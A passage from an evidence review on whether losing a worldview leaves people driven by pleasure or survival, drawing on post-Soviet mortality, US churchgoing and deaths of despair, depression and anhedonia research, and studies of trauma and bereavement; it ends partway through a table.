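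The economists Earle and Gehlbach (2010), in *Mass Privatisation and the Post-Communist Mortality Crisis*, re-examined the same comparison and found that the link did not hold when they recalculated the measure of privatisation, allowed a short delay before a policy could affect deaths, or accounted for how mortality was already changing in each country. They found no sign that privatisation had raised mortality in Russia's regions in the early 1990s, and little support for the idea that it had raised mortality by increasing unemployment. Gerry, Mickiewicz and Nikoloski (2010), in *Did Mass Privatisation really increase post-Communist male mortality?*, also challenged the result using the original data.

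The dates are a particular problem for the privatisation theory. Russia announced its programme in December 1992 and completed it in June 1994, according to a letter from Gerry reported by RFE/RL, an American-funded broadcaster. The programme can't have caused any of the extra deaths in 1992, and probably caused few in 1993. Stuckler's team defended its work, and Gerry was still disputing it three years later in *Re-revisiting the mass privatisation e Mortality debate* (2012). The critics have the better case on privatisation in Russia. But they did not show that the wider economic crisis was harmless, because prices, wages and jobs were already changing before any factory was privatised.

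Stuckler and colleagues also reported that social ties seemed to protect people. Where more than 45 percent of the population belonged to at least one organisation, such as a church, union or sports club, privatisation was associated with a rise of only 3.4 percent in men's death rates, though the plausible range runs from a fall of 5.4 percent to a rise of 12.3 percent. The finding also depends on the disputed analysis. If the finding is correct, a man who loses his job and his country's official beliefs may be much safer when he still belongs to such an organisation.

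### Who had lost a worldview?

Few death records show whether the person believed in communism. Many Soviet citizens may have cared little for it by 1991, much as many Finnish Lutherans seem to care little for Lutheran doctrine. But researchers can look for an effect of lost belief in some indirect ways.

Latvia's independence in 1991 was a defeat for the Soviet order, but the many Latvians who had campaigned for it might have been expected to gain a sense of national purpose. Between 1990 and 1994, male premature deaths rose from 1,090 to 1,773 per 100,000 in Latvia and from 1,113 to 1,875 in Russia, according to *Geographical divides in male premature mortality in the CEE–FSU European region*. A new national cause evidently didn't protect Latvia from the crisis. The comparison is imperfect because Latvia also had a large Russian-speaking population, for whom independence may have been a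 loss, and the national figures combine the two groups.

Belarus left the Soviet Union at the same time as Russia, yet the two countries' death rates diverged. *The Huge Reduction in Adult Male Mortality in Belarus and Russia* reports that the gap narrowed after the anti-alcohol campaign began in 1985 and widened again after 1991. Something other than the end of Soviet communism must have caused the divergence.

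Jukkala and colleagues found that from the mid-1990s to 2005, suicide fell fastest among the oldest Russians and rose among people under 35, although people who had spent fifty years working for a socialist future presumably had more to lose than those still at school when it collapsed. They mention an earlier suggestion that pensioners gained standing in their families because their pensions, though small, were actually paid, unlike many wages, and they used them to support their grown-up children. Supporting their families would have given them a reason to live that didn't depend on communism.

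The young Russians' worries included finding a job that matched their skills. Their situation resembles Merton's version of anomie, in which people know what they want but can't find an acceptable way to get it. But suicide rates among the young also rose relative to those of other age groups in several industrial countries that had no revolution, so the Russian trend may have had little to do with the Soviet collapse in 1991.

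The large changes in mortality followed alcohol and economic disruption much more closely than they followed the decline of communist ideology. Lost belief may still have done harm. Some convinced communists may well have despaired, and a few thousand such cases would be hard to detect in national statistics.

### Why people drank

Heavy drinking after a collapse is ambiguous evidence for fallback, in which pleasure takes over from a lost purpose. People may also drink to self-medicate their distress, or because an old habit has become cheaper.

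In 1984, a hypothetical fitter at a factory in Barnaul, one of the cities in Zaridze's study, drinks a bottle of vodka every Friday with the men from his shift. In 1986 he drinks half as much, because the nearest shop has closed and vodka costs more. By 1993 he drinks two bottles a week. A kiosk by the factory gate sells cheap spirits, the factory hasn't paid him since the spring, and nobody believes in the five-year plan any more, so any of these could explain the increase.

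Only the old habit easily explains 1986. He already wanted to drink, and the campaign made drinking harder. Danilova and colleagues describe binge drinking and a preference for vodka as long-standing Russian patterns, and life expectancy tracked alcohol poisoning even before 1984, though less closely than it did later. Once the controls ended, the same desire would have been enough to raise consumption. This would count as fallback even though the desire need not have replaced anything, as with Anna's sex life once her church's prohibition goes.

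Distress probably contributed to the rise in deaths. Danilova and colleagues attributed the rise in the early 1990s to stress and uncertainty as well as cheap alcohol, but these arrived together. The currency crisis of 1998 makes it a little easier to separate their effects. Spirits had been cheap for years by then, but many Russians suddenly lost their savings, and life expectancy, which had been recovering, fell again. That distress was about money, though, and the official worldview had already collapsed.

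Fallback in the fuller sense has the least support. If pleasure had replaced purpose, people should also have pursued pleasures that had not become cheaper, and death records don't show whether they did. The drinking wasn't very stable either. Zaridze and colleagues interviewed some men twice, about three years apart. Of the 321 who first reported drinking at least three bottles a week, only 41 still did at the second interview, and 185 reported less than one. Some may have lied, and others may have described an unusually bad month the first time. But most of these men don't seem to have organised their lives around vodka for long.

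The heavy drinkers were more than doubling their risk of dying before 55, so a survival drive did not take over in them either. It could have in other people. Four out of five men in the study reported drinking less than a bottle a week, and although heavy drinkers were probably less likely to take part, it would be a mistake to treat the people who died as typical of how Russians responded. These figures would not show whether someone had spent the crisis growing potatoes and looking for a second job.

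### Churchgoing and deaths of despair in the United States

The American evidence separates loss of belief from other losses rather better, because states repealed their Sunday trading laws without a wider political collapse. In the study described earlier, Giles and colleagues found that after the repeals, middle-aged people went to church less and more of them died from suicide, drugs and alcohol. These "deaths of despair", as economists call them, rose by about 4 percent.

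Giles and colleagues used the repeals to explain a larger change. Among white Americans aged 45 to 64, deaths of despair fell through the 1980s, then began to rise in the early 1990s. By 1996 the rate was 38.5 per 100,000, compared with about 33 if the earlier trend had continued. Purdue Pharma didn't introduce the opioid painkiller OxyContin until that year, so it can't have started the rise. Churchgoing had begun to drop sharply a few years before the rise. It fell most among middle-aged white people without a college degree, whose deaths later rose the most. States with larger falls in attendance tended to have larger rises in deaths.

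To estimate how much of the rise came from the decline of religion, they assumed that a 10-point fall in weekly attendance causes 2 extra deaths per 100,000, as it seemed to after the repeals. Attendance among people without degrees fell by about 10 points between 1986 and 1992, and by 1995 their deaths were about 5 per 100,000 above the trend. By this estimate, the decline of religion accounts for 2 of those 5 deaths, or about 40 percent of the rise.

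This figure depends heavily on its assumptions. If the repeals cut attendance by only 5 points, the low end of the estimated range, then each lost point of attendance did twice as much harm and the share becomes 80 percent. When Giles and colleagues left out each state's own long-term trend, they estimated more than 5 extra deaths instead of 2. The calculation also assumes that leaving church has the same effect whatever the reason. The repeals gave people something else to do on Sunday, while much of the later decline came from liberals and moderates who disliked the politics of the religious right. People who stopped going because they had other things to do may miss the company more than people who left because they could no longer stand church.

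In the Institute for Family Studies' *Did the Decline in Religiosity Cause Deaths of Despair?*, Charles Fain Lehman of the Manhattan Institute, a conservative think tank, accepted that religious ties probably protect people. But he thought the supply of drugs, especially synthetic opioids such as fentanyl, had a much larger effect. This is clearly right for the years since 2000, and Giles and colleagues did not claim to explain the later opioid crisis. Their results were strongest for suicide and less certain for poisoning and liver disease, so a single explanation based on despair may not fit all three causes of death.

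Another objection, raised in The Economist's *Power of the pew*, is that legal Sunday alcohol sales might account for some of the deaths. Giles and colleagues had anticipated this. They studied general bans on Sunday work and trade, which were mostly separate from the rules on selling alcohol. They also cited earlier work in which heavy drinking rose after repeal only among people who had been religious beforehand. If easier access to alcohol were the main cause, irreligious people should have drunk more too.

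That earlier result is also consistent with the loss of a religious restraint, since churches often discourage drinking and people who stop attending no longer hear the sermons. Giles and colleagues suggested that attendance might protect people through adherence to religious rules, friendship, or practical help in hard times, but they couldn't tell which mattered most. Because prayer and belief in God hardly changed, few of these people can have lost God as an organizing value concept. In Durkheim's terms, their deaths look more egoistic than anomic, because these people had lost company and nothing suggests that their wants had grown.

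Giles and colleagues also tested whether accusations of sexual abuse against priests were related to deaths. These accusations might come closer to a loss of conviction than a new Sunday shopping law does, because a Catholic who reads about a case in her own diocese may stop trusting what the priest tells her while keeping her free Sundays and her friends in the parish. They found no consistent relationship, but the estimates were too imprecise to rule one out. The accusations are also an imperfect measure of lost faith, since a Catholic can lose all trust in her bishop without doubting God.

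## Depression and disorders of motivation

Death records don't show what people had stopped wanting before they died, but psychologists can ask depressed patients what they want and measure how hard they will work for it. Depression is also a severe test of the fallback hypothesis, because the desires for food, sex and continued life often weaken along with the sense of purpose. If these basic drives didn't depend on higher aims, someone who no longer saw any point in their work should still have them.

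### Drives that weaken together

The Beck Depression Inventory, a common questionnaire, has items on loss of pleasure, interest, energy and sex drive. In *Worth the 'EEfRT'?*, Treadway, Buckholtz and colleagues (2009) combined these four items into a score for anhedonia. A patient who scores high on all four has lost sexual desire along with the rest, the opposite of the rampant desire Frankl described.

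Up to 90 percent of people with major depression may have anhedonia, according to Pillny, Renz and colleagues (2026) in *Effort-Based Decision Making in Psychopathology*. They also cite research in which anhedonia predicted suicidal thoughts, so the wish to live can weaken too. Some people dying of a physical illness also want death to come sooner, so this wish may weaken without depression. Part of the drive to survive probably remains even in severe depression. A man who thinks about suicide every evening may still jump out of the way of a lorry. But he no longer wants to go on living as a goal to plan for, and survival would have to be that kind of goal to replace a lost purpose.

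Appetite is less consistent. Schulz, Klaus and colleagues (2026), in *Blunted anticipation, but not consummation, of food rewards in depression*, note that it often increases in some patients and decreases in others. Someone who eats much more after becoming depressed is not necessarily a case of fallback. Metabolic disorders are common in depression and could affect hunger directly, and a person can eat more without finding food any more worthwhile.

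### Wanting and liking

"Loss of pleasure" can mean that someone no longer enjoys things or no longer pursues them. Until the late 1980s, most neuroscientists assumed that the two went together. The leading theory was that dopamine, a chemical messenger in the brain, produced the feeling of pleasure. The neuroscientist Kent Berridge recalled in *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation* (2018) that he and his colleagues believed this too, until their experiments on rats changed their minds.

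Researchers measured how much rats liked food by their immediate reactions to its taste, which didn't require the rats to do anything to get it. Rats that had lost most of their dopamine still reacted normally to pleasant tastes and ate food that was easy to reach. But when rats lost dopamine in the ventral striatum, a region involved in motivation, they became less willing to work for a larger reward and settled for whatever took little effort. According to *Reconceptualizing anhedonia*, raising dopamine made rats run more eagerly towards sweet food and work harder for it, without reliably making them like it more.

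Berridge called the two processes "wanting" and "liking", using quotation marks to show that they can operate without a conscious wish or feeling. *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On* describes how this distinction also solved a puzzle about addiction. Repeated drug use can make the dopamine system more sensitive. If dopamine produces wanting, addicts can then crave the drug more while enjoying it no more than before. They should enjoy each dose more, and perhaps need less of the drug, if dopamine were pleasure, but this is not what happens.

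Depression might reduce people's desire to seek pleasure while leaving their capacity for it intact. A depressed woman may enjoy swimming every time she goes but hardly ever manage to pack her bag. This matters for the fallback hypothesis, because pleasure can only take over as a motive if people still want it.

### How hard people will work

Treadway and colleagues built their task to measure wanting separately from liking. They adapted it from experiments in which rats choose between a small reward for little work and a larger one for more work. They tested 61 undergraduates, selected from a group of 324 so that some enjoyed life much less than others.

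On each trial, a student had five seconds to choose between two tasks. The easy one required 30 button presses in 7 seconds with the index finger of the dominant hand, for a possible $1.00. The hard one required 100 presses in 21 seconds with the little finger of the other hand, for a possible $1.24 to $4.30. A student who finished the chosen task had a 12, 50 or 88 percent chance of winning the money. The screen showed the chance for that trial, which was the same for both tasks. The session lasted 20 minutes, and a hard trial took about 30 seconds, compared with 15 for an easy one, so choosing the hard task left less time for later trials. At the end, the researchers paid each student for two winning trials picked at random.

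Suppose the hard task offers $4.00 and the chance of winning is 50 percent. On average, the easy task is worth 0.5 × $1.00 = $0.50 and the hard task is worth 0.5 × $4.00 = $2.00. The student must decide whether an extra $1.50 on average is worth 70 more presses with an awkward finger. The table gives the same calculation for all three chances of winning. Its last column shows how anhedonia affected choices when the hard task offered more than $3.50, for a student who scored 12 points (about one standard deviation) higher on the main anhedonia questionnaire.

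| Chance of winning | Value of easy task | Value of hard task at $4.00 | Expected gain from hard task | Odds that the more anhedonic student chooses it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12% | $0.12 | $0.48 | $0.36 | 27% lower, possibly by chance |
| 50% | $0.50 | $2.00 | $1.50 | 48% lower |
| 88% | $0.88 | $3.52 | $2.64 | 7% lower, possibly by chance |

If one student chose the hard task on 75 percent of the trials with a large reward and an even chance of winning it, we would expect the more anhedonic student to choose it on about 61 percent. Over all trials the effect was smaller, with the odds of choosing the hard task about 16 percent lower. Fatigue or weak fingers can't explain this, since every student completed at least 96 percent of the trials they began. Anhedonic students seem to have worked almost as willingly as other students when a large reward was nearly certain. They were also more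 influenced by whether the previous trial had paid out. This pattern looks more like being easily discouraged than being indifferent to money.

These students had few symptoms of depression, and later research has not clearly supported the result in people like them. Pillny and colleagues combined 68 studies of similar choices. In 15 comparisons between healthy people and people who had high anhedonia, low motivation or mild depressive symptoms but no diagnosis, the average difference in their choices was zero. Comparing groups can miss a gradual relationship like the one Treadway and colleagues found, but it should have detected a strong one.

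People with diagnosed depression chose less effort than healthy people, by 0.28 standard deviations. If scores follow a bell curve, about 61 percent of healthy people score above the average depressed person; 50 percent would mean no difference. The deficit was larger in schizophrenia (0.40) and bipolar disorder (0.39). None of the studies excluded people taking psychiatric drugs, and those drugs might affect their choices.

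Individual studies have produced different results on whether depressed people are less willing to exert effort. *Major depression symptom severity associations with willingness to exert effort* (2024) found no reliable difference between depressed and other participants in how much they avoided mental or physical effort, and lists several earlier studies with the same result. *Using the grip strength effort task to measure reward processing dysfunction* (2025) suggests one reason for the mixed results. More than a quarter of its 40 depressed participants always chose the harder task, regardless of the reward, compared with fewer than a tenth of the healthy participants. The depressed group appeared less willing to work for large rewards only after the researchers excluded these people, who also expected punishment more than others did. Perhaps some of them were working hard to avoid doing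 badly, though the study did not test this.

### Learning and enjoyment

*Reward-Processing Behavior in Depressed Participants Relative to Healthy Volunteers* (Halahakoon, Kieslich and colleagues, 2020) covered a wider range of tasks, in 48 studies with 3,154 participants. The largest difference between the groups was in reward bias (0.64 standard deviations). In tests of reward bias, people make a difficult visual judgement, and one correct answer is rewarded more often than the other. Healthy people start to favour that answer when they are unsure, and depressed people do so less. Depressed people were also worse at learning from rewards which option to choose (0.35 standard deviations), but rewards sped up their responses about as much as healthy people's.

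These figures may be too high. The average study had 33 people in each group but needed 133 to reliably detect a difference of the usual size, and there were signs that studies with weaker results had gone unpublished. *Reinforcement Learning in Patients With Mood and Anxiety Disorders vs Control Individuals* (Pike and Robinson, 2022) used computer models of learning and got a rather different result. Patients learned slightly faster than healthy people from punishment, by about 0.11 standard deviations, and almost equally fast from reward. In *Anhedonic Traits Do Not Impair Performance in a 3-Arm Bandit Task* (2026), anhedonic people learned as well as others did from both reward and punishment.

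If the result on punishment is right, people with depression may keep more of their motivation to avoid harm than to seek pleasure. A depressed man might ignore his friends' invitations but still answer every letter from the tax office. Avoiding harm could even be a limited kind of fallback motivation. But the measured effect is tiny, and the estimate pools people with depression and people with anxiety disorders, whom we would expect to be sensitive to threats anyway.

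Studies disagree about whether depression reduces enjoyment. Schulz and colleagues asked 52 depressed patients and 51 healthy people to rate how much they wanted and liked various snacks, first from pictures, then with the food in front of them and as they tasted it. From the pictures, patients wanted the snacks about 5 points less on a scale of 0 to 100, but this difference disappeared once the food was there. Patients liked the snacks as much as healthy people did at every stage. The difference in wanting was only just statistically reliable, but the evidence against a loss of enjoyment was stronger. The results were about nine times more likely if patients' liking did not fall relative to healthy people's between the pictures and the real food than if it did.

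Snacks are a narrow kind of pleasure, though, and even for sweet tastes the evidence is inconclusive. *Taste dysfunction as a predictor of depression in schizophrenia* (2024) pooled four studies of how pleasant depressed people find sugar solutions. It found no statistically reliable difference, but with only 222 participants it could not rule out a large loss of pleasure. *A meta-analysis of emotional reactivity in major depressive disorder* covered 19 laboratory studies and found that depressed people reacted less strongly to both pleasant things (by 0.53 standard deviations) and unpleasant ones (by 0.25). Daily life may also differ from the laboratory. In *Diminished Anticipatory and Consummatory Pleasure in Dysphoria*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2019) questioned 100 students several times a day for two weeks. Those with low mood reported less pleasure both when looking forward to things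 and while doing them.

Depressed people probably keep more of their capacity to enjoy things than the word "anhedonia" suggests, at least when the pleasure is simple and immediate. Most will also work for a few dollars. But if their sense of purpose had been suppressing a strong desire for pleasure, losing that purpose should make them seek rewards more than healthy people do. These studies mostly find that they seek rewards somewhat less.

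### Patients who act only when prompted

Brain damage can separate ability from initiative much more sharply. In auto-activation deficit, people start almost nothing themselves. *Exploration Deficits Under Ecological Conditions as a Marker of Apathy* describes patients who stay in the same place all day without speaking or taking any initiative. Outside prompting can partly reverse this for a while. The condition typically follows damage to both sides of the basal ganglia, deep brain structures that help people select and start actions. *Neurobehavioral Initiation and Motivation Problems After Acquired Brain Injury* also lists damage to the thalamus or the middle of the frontal lobes as possible causes.

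Suppose that Anna, while still a believer, suffers an injury of this kind. If a friend drives her to the food bank and hands her a box of tins, she sorts them correctly. If asked, she agrees that God wants her to feed the hungry. But on a Saturday when nobody comes, she sits in her kitchen until dark. She would have lost motivation without losing her belief. Her organizing value concept would be intact, and she could still explain what follows from it, but she would not act on it without prompting.

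Real patients provide somewhat weaker evidence than this invented one. Someone who sorts tins because a friend told her to may simply be following instructions. To show that she still cares about the hungry, a researcher would need to prompt her to choose between several things and see whether she chose in line with her old values. Experts also give different accounts of what these patients feel. *Cognitive, Emotional, and Auto-Activation Dimensions of Apathy in Parkinson's Disease* describes a view in which the damage leaves emotional responses intact but weakens the link between a reward and the behaviour that would obtain it. *The Possible Role of Apathy on Conflict Monitoring* reports that patients usually have flattened emotions and anhedonia, and that their reactions to emotional events are weak and brief. If so, many of them may value things less as well as failing to act.

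One case supports the idea of a weakened link to reward. *Dopamine reverses reward insensitivity in apathy following globus pallidus lesions* (Adam, Leff and colleagues, 2013) describes a patient who became profoundly apathetic after small areas of damage in the basal ganglia on both sides of the brain. Rewards had unusually little influence on the patient's decisions, which were measured through eye movements that need almost no physical effort. Dopamine treatment restored the patient's response to reward, so treating this part of the problem did not require a new reason to act.

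A person can therefore have a reason for doing something, and be able to do it, without being moved to do it. Most theories of lost faith or lost meaning focus on the reasons and take the ability and the motivation for granted. Basic drives depend on these too. *Exploration Deficits* describes a study of people with a form of frontotemporal dementia, which damages the front of the brain, in a room with their favourite food, drinks, magazines and music. If pleasure took over whenever higher aims failed, these things should have occupied them, but they explored the room less than healthy people did and the treats did not attract them. Their disease also damages the ability to judge what is rewarding, so they may no longer have valued these things.

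### Whether lost meaning comes first

Depression and lack of meaning are closely related. *Anxiety and Depression in a Non-Clinical Sample of Young Polish Adults* cites a sample of 18-to-24-year-olds in which people who felt their lives had more meaning tended to be less depressed (r = −.53). Frankl would say that emptiness leads to depression. But depression may also make a good life seem pointless, and a single survey can't distinguish between these explanations.

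*Meaning in life* (2025) followed older patients with several chronic illnesses and measured their depression and sense of meaning three times. Among patients who were equally depressed at the start, those who scored one standard deviation higher on meaning were about 0.15 standard deviations less depressed at the first follow-up. Meaning at the first follow-up did not predict depression at the second. Patients who were more depressed at one measurement had less sense of meaning at the next, by 0.21 standard deviations at the first follow-up and 0.23 at the second.

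The effect of meaning on later depression also became statistically unreliable when the researchers used a two-question depression scale instead of the nine-question one. The two questions cover low mood and loss of interest, the symptoms a theory of lost meaning should predict best. But a two-question scale is less precise, so this is only weak evidence against the theory.

Anoschin, Zürn and Remmers (2024), in *Longitudinal Associations of Experiential and Reflective Dimensions of Meaning in Life*, found signs that meaning in life and depressive symptoms affect each other, but were cautious about claiming causation. They also distinguished feeling that life has meaning from thinking about whether it does. People with more depressive symptoms thought about it more. Someone who keeps asking what the point of everything is may therefore be showing a symptom of depression. Leo Tolstoy and John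 Stuart Mill wrote about such crises, and their philosophical questions may have followed their low mood.

On this evidence, depression leads to lost meaning somewhat more consistently than lost meaning leads to depression. Neither effect is large, and a third factor, such as worsening pain, could produce both. The surveys also mostly capture ordinary ups and downs. A retired teacher whose sense of purpose falls slightly after a bad winter has not lost an organizing value concept, so we can't learn from her answers what would happen if she did. The studies of people who left a religion come closer to that situation, and in those studies too, a low sense of purpose often came before the departure.

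### Acting before wanting to

Behavioural activation treats depression by starting with what patients do rather than what they believe, which suggests that people can act before they recover a sense of purpose. A therapist helps the patient notice which situations they avoid and what happens when they do, then plans specific activities that used to be rewarding or serve a goal. The patient carries out the plan whether or not they feel like it.

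Suppose a postman who used to play the trombone in a brass band has stopped going because he sees no point in it. He and his therapist agree that he will attend rehearsal for half an hour on Thursday and record his mood before and after, without debating whether there is a point. If he enjoys it even a little, he has a reason to go again, and his interest may gradually return. The food study by Schulz and colleagues may help explain why this could work, because depressed patients wanted the snacks less only when they saw them as pictures. Rehearsal may likewise appeal to him more once he is there than when he thinks about it at home, although the analogy deserves little weight.

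*Cost and Outcome of Behavioural Activation versus Cognitive Behavioural Therapy for Depression* (Richards, Ekers and colleagues, 2016) reports the results of COBRA, then the largest trial of behavioural activation. The researchers randomly assigned 440 adults with major depression in Devon, Durham and Leeds to behavioural activation or to cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT), in which patients identify negative beliefs and test whether they are accurate. Qualified therapists gave the CBT, while junior mental health workers with no professional training in psychotherapy gave the behavioural activation after five days of instruction. Patients in both groups could have up to 20 hour-long sessions over 16 weeks, and four more later.

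The main outcome was the score after a year on a depression questionnaire that runs from 0 to 27. The average score fell from 17.7 to 8.4 with behavioural activation and from 17.4 to 8.4 with CBT. After adjustment, the treatments differed by 0.1 points, with a plausible range of −1.3 to 1.5. Richards and colleagues had decided in advance to count behavioural activation as no worse than CBT if they could rule out a disadvantage of 1.9 points, and they did. In each group, 66 percent of those with complete data had recovered.

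The trial had some weaknesses. A year later, the researchers had no main result for 21 percent of the behavioural activation group and 14 percent of the CBT group, though estimating the missing scores did not change the conclusion. Almost a third of patients attended fewer than eight sessions. About 78 percent were taking antidepressants, and there was no untreated group, so some of the improvement in both groups probably came from drugs or from time. The evidence that behavioural activation works has to come from earlier trials, for which Richards and colleagues cite a pooled advantage of 3.8 points over control conditions.

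COBRA suggests that patients can do as well without a therapist who directly challenges their beliefs, but it doesn't show that beliefs are irrelevant. The postman might conclude after three rehearsals that life isn't pointless after all, and that belief might keep him going. CBT also includes planned activities, so the two treatments overlap. The trial also didn't measure whether patients became active before they regained interest, as the theory behind behavioral activation predicts.

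Depression can also improve more than anhedonia does. Pugh and colleagues found in a 2025 meta-analysis that existing psychological and drug treatments for depression improve anhedonia only modestly, according to HMP Global Learning Network. A patient may sleep better and feel less guilty but still want very little.

### Whether a fault in the machinery counts

The main objection to using any of this evidence is that depression is an illness. Perhaps it damages the processes that turn values into action, while calmly concluding that God doesn't exist leaves them intact. An injury to the basal ganglia is an obvious case of such damage. The results from Pillny and colleagues also support the objection, because people with a diagnosis chose less effort while those who merely had low interest or motivation did not. If reduced effort comes with the illness and not with low interest alone, it may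 be weak evidence about healthy people who have lost a worldview.

Depression can reduce appetite, sexual desire and ambition together, which shows that they depend partly on shared mechanisms and that none of them is certain to persist. This doesn't show that they stop when a person gives up a belief, because for that to follow, losing the belief would have to damage those mechanisms.

Losing a belief may lead to depression in some people. The studies of meaning are consistent with a modest effect on later depression, and some of the people who left their faith in the study by Hui and colleagues got worse. For them, the loss of belief and the fault in the machinery of motivation would be parts of the same event, so the objection that depression is a fault rather than a loss of belief fails. Depression is a poor model of what happened to the leavers who felt better afterwards.

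The objection also gives the fallback hypothesis less support than it seems to. A former believer whose motivational machinery still works will go on wanting food, company and a long life, but they wanted these before losing their faith. Working machinery doesn't make these drives stronger, and it could just as well keep Anna going to the food bank.

None of the studies of people leaving a religion gave them an effort task. A researcher could ask members to choose between easy and hard work, sometimes to earn money for themselves and sometimes for a charity they care about, then repeat the test after some of them had left. If former believers who were not depressed worked harder than before for their own money and less hard for the charity, that would be good evidence for fallback. If they worked less hard for both, they would have the loss of motivation seen in depression without having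 the illness.

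## People facing trauma or terminal illness

A car crash or a cancer diagnosis can end many of a person's plans in a single day, and the person may not have been depressed or losing their beliefs beforehand. If their motivation then changes, the event is more likely to be the cause than leaving was for many people who left a church. Terminal illness is also a hard test of the survival drive, because patients have lost most of their future and can't get it back by trying harder.

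### Shattered assumptions

Victims of crime, illness and accidents often say they never thought it could happen to them. Someone may know that one person in four gets cancer and still not really expect to get it. The psychologist Ronnie Janoff-Bulman (1989), in *Assumptive Worlds and the Stress of Traumatic Events*, took this as a clue to what people normally assume without noticing. They assume that the world and other people are mostly good, that events make sense because misfortune tends to spare people who are decent or careful, and that they themselves are decent, careful or at least lucky.

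People usually keep such general beliefs by explaining away whatever doesn't fit. A rape or a house fire is too vivid to explain away, but giving up the beliefs all at once could undermine everything that depends on them. Janoff-Bulman thought this dilemma explained some reactions that puzzle outsiders. A man who blames himself for leaving a window open can go on believing that careful people don't get burgled. Denial slows the change to a pace the victim can bear, and unwanted memories keep returning until the victim has fitted the event into their beliefs. Her later book, *Shattered assumptions* (1992), gave the theory its usual name.

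Unlike God's will or honour, these assumptions concern how the world works rather than what is worth doing. But many aims depend on them. A shopkeeper who no longer believes that hard work is rewarded may start opening his shop later, even though he still wants money just as much.

Janoff-Bulman tested the theory on 338 students, of whom 83 had suffered incest, rape, the death of a parent or sibling, a fire that destroyed their home or a disabling accident. These victims averaged 18.4 for self-worth and 17.2 for belief in a good world, compared with 21.3 and 18.4 for the other students. Each score came from four statements, each with eight possible answers, so victims' belief in a good world was lower by about a third of a step per statement. They thought the world was about as just and controllable as other students did. These results hardly show that the victims' beliefs were shattered,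 and a single survey can't show that the events caused even these differences.

Later tests gave mixed results. In *The World Assumptions Questionnaire*, Kaler (2009) found that only three of the eight scales in Janoff-Bulman's questionnaire consistently showed at least a medium-sized difference between people who had experienced trauma and people who had not. Kaler also thought Janoff-Bulman's questionnaire was flawed, partly because its statements grouped together differently from one study to the next.

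Poulin and Silver (2019), in *When are assumptions shaken?*, surveyed 2,138 American adults repeatedly over three years, which let them question people before negative life events as well as after. Such events were reported by 91.6 percent of participants. In *How Stress Can Change Your Mind*, written for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology, Poulin reported that worldviews changed only slightly on average, with no sign of shattering. Crime and broken relationships were the most likely to affect people's belief that the world is good. Serious illness and injury had more effect on how fair or controllable they thought the world was.

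Poulin gives the example of Janel, a 43-year-old woman with metastatic breast cancer. On the night of her diagnosis she mourned the grandchildren she would probably never see, but she still thinks there is much more good than bad in the world. She seems to have lost some of her most important goals while keeping that belief.

A small average change could hide a few people whose beliefs collapsed, but even extreme events seem to have limited effects. *World Beliefs Moderate the Effects of Trauma and Severe Illness* (Kerry, Hämpke and colleagues, 2025) cites research in which Holocaust survivors saw the world as only moderately less good than similar people did. In *Evil is Real and Attitude is Everything*, a study of 58 wrongly convicted people, participants described their worldviews changing for both better and worse.

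Kerry and colleagues also compared 484 healthy volunteers with 74 people who had cancer and 117 who had cystic fibrosis, and found that all three groups held much the same beliefs about the world. The cystic fibrosis patients provide little evidence about whether illness shatters people's assumptions, because they were born with the disease and had no healthy period in which to form rosier ones. Among people who believed that the world is just and that things tend to heal or can be improved, the ill were no more distressed than the healthy, but among people who doubted this, the ill were clearly more distressed. Such beliefs may protect people, or distress may make the beliefs harder to hold.

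According to *Do Shattered Worldviews Lead to Complicated Grief?* (Mancini, Prati and Bonanno, 2011), worldviews and grief may affect each other. People who believed in a just world and accepted death before their spouse died were less depressed six months after the loss. But in a second group of bereaved people, beliefs four months after the death did not predict symptoms at eighteen months, while early symptoms predicted people's later views of how good the world is. This resembles the finding that depression leads to lost meaning more consistently than the reverse.

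### One bereaved mother

In *Making Sense of the Meaning Literature*, the psychologist Crystal Park (2010) combined Janoff-Bulman's ideas with those of several other theorists. In her model, distress comes from a mismatch between global meaning (a person's general beliefs, goals and sense of purpose) and situational meaning (how the person understands a particular event).

In an invented example, a bookkeeper named Ruth has a 15-year-old son, Daniel, who dies when a van hits his bicycle. Before the accident, her global meaning included the belief that careful people stay safe and the goal of seeing Daniel grow up. Many smaller goals, such as working overtime to pay for his education, depended on that goal.

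Ruth then judges that neither she nor Daniel could have prevented his death, because he had his lights on and the driver had fallen asleep. This contradicts her belief about careful people. His death also makes her goal impossible, and would have done so even if she had always thought the world dangerous. Most theorists emphasise the damage to beliefs, but Park suggested that losing goals and purpose may cause even more distress.

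According to the model, this distress drives Ruth to reduce the mismatch. Some of the process is involuntary, as when she keeps picturing the road. She can also work at it deliberately, either by changing how she sees the accident (assimilation) or by changing her general beliefs and goals (accommodation). If she persuades herself that Daniel must have been careless, she keeps her old belief, though doing so is painful, whereas if she accepts that luck matters more than she thought, she changes that belief. Neither gives her back a goal, but she might find one in campaigning for a cycle lane on the road where he died.

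Park calls the results "meanings made". Ruth should feel better if they reduce the mismatch. If she keeps asking why it happened without finding an answer, the search may only be brooding, and she may get worse.

The cycle lane campaign would count as rebuilding if it came to direct much of Ruth's life. Park notes that many people have devoted themselves to a related cause after violence or war, though she doesn't estimate how many. But Park's model mainly explains why people feel distressed and how they recover, so it leaves out much of what motivates them in the meantime. Ruth may get up for work and cook for her younger daughter throughout the months when nothing makes sense to her. That would be persistence, which doesn't require her to make any meaning. *Meaning and coping orientation of bereaved parents* (Albuquerque, Buyukcan-Tetik and colleagues, 2017) uses a model that leaves more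 room for persistence, in which parents attend partly to the death and partly to the other difficulties that follow from it.

Park herself thought that the theory had developed much further than the evidence for it. Most researchers had questioned people only once, after the event, so they couldn't see beliefs or goals change. It was also unclear what people meant when they said they had made sense of a death. One bereaved man said he had, and then explained that "the sense of his death is that there is no sense". Twelve years later, in *Meaning Making Following Trauma* (2022), Park cited a study of students whose symptoms of post-traumatic stress fell as the mismatch shrank, but she noted that few researchers had tested the whole sequence.

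Other psychologists doubt that people need to make meaning. George Bonanno of Columbia University and his colleagues argued that people who never search for meaning do at least as well as those who search, and that the search is mostly a sign of distress. They had reason to think so, because many of the people they followed after a loss never seemed to have a crisis.

### How many people have a crisis

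Bonanno and other researchers measure people's symptoms at least three times, then use a statistical model to group people whose symptoms follow a similar course. *Trajectories of resilience and dysfunction following potential trauma* (Galatzer-Levy, Huang and Bonanno, 2018) combined 54 such studies of bereavement, war, accidents, illness and other severe events, and found four common patterns.

| Pattern | Course of symptoms | Average share of people | Plausible range |
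|---|---|---|---|
| Resilience | Stay low throughout | 65.7% | 61.6–69.8% |
| Recovery | Rise, then slowly fall | 20.8% | 16.2–25.8% |
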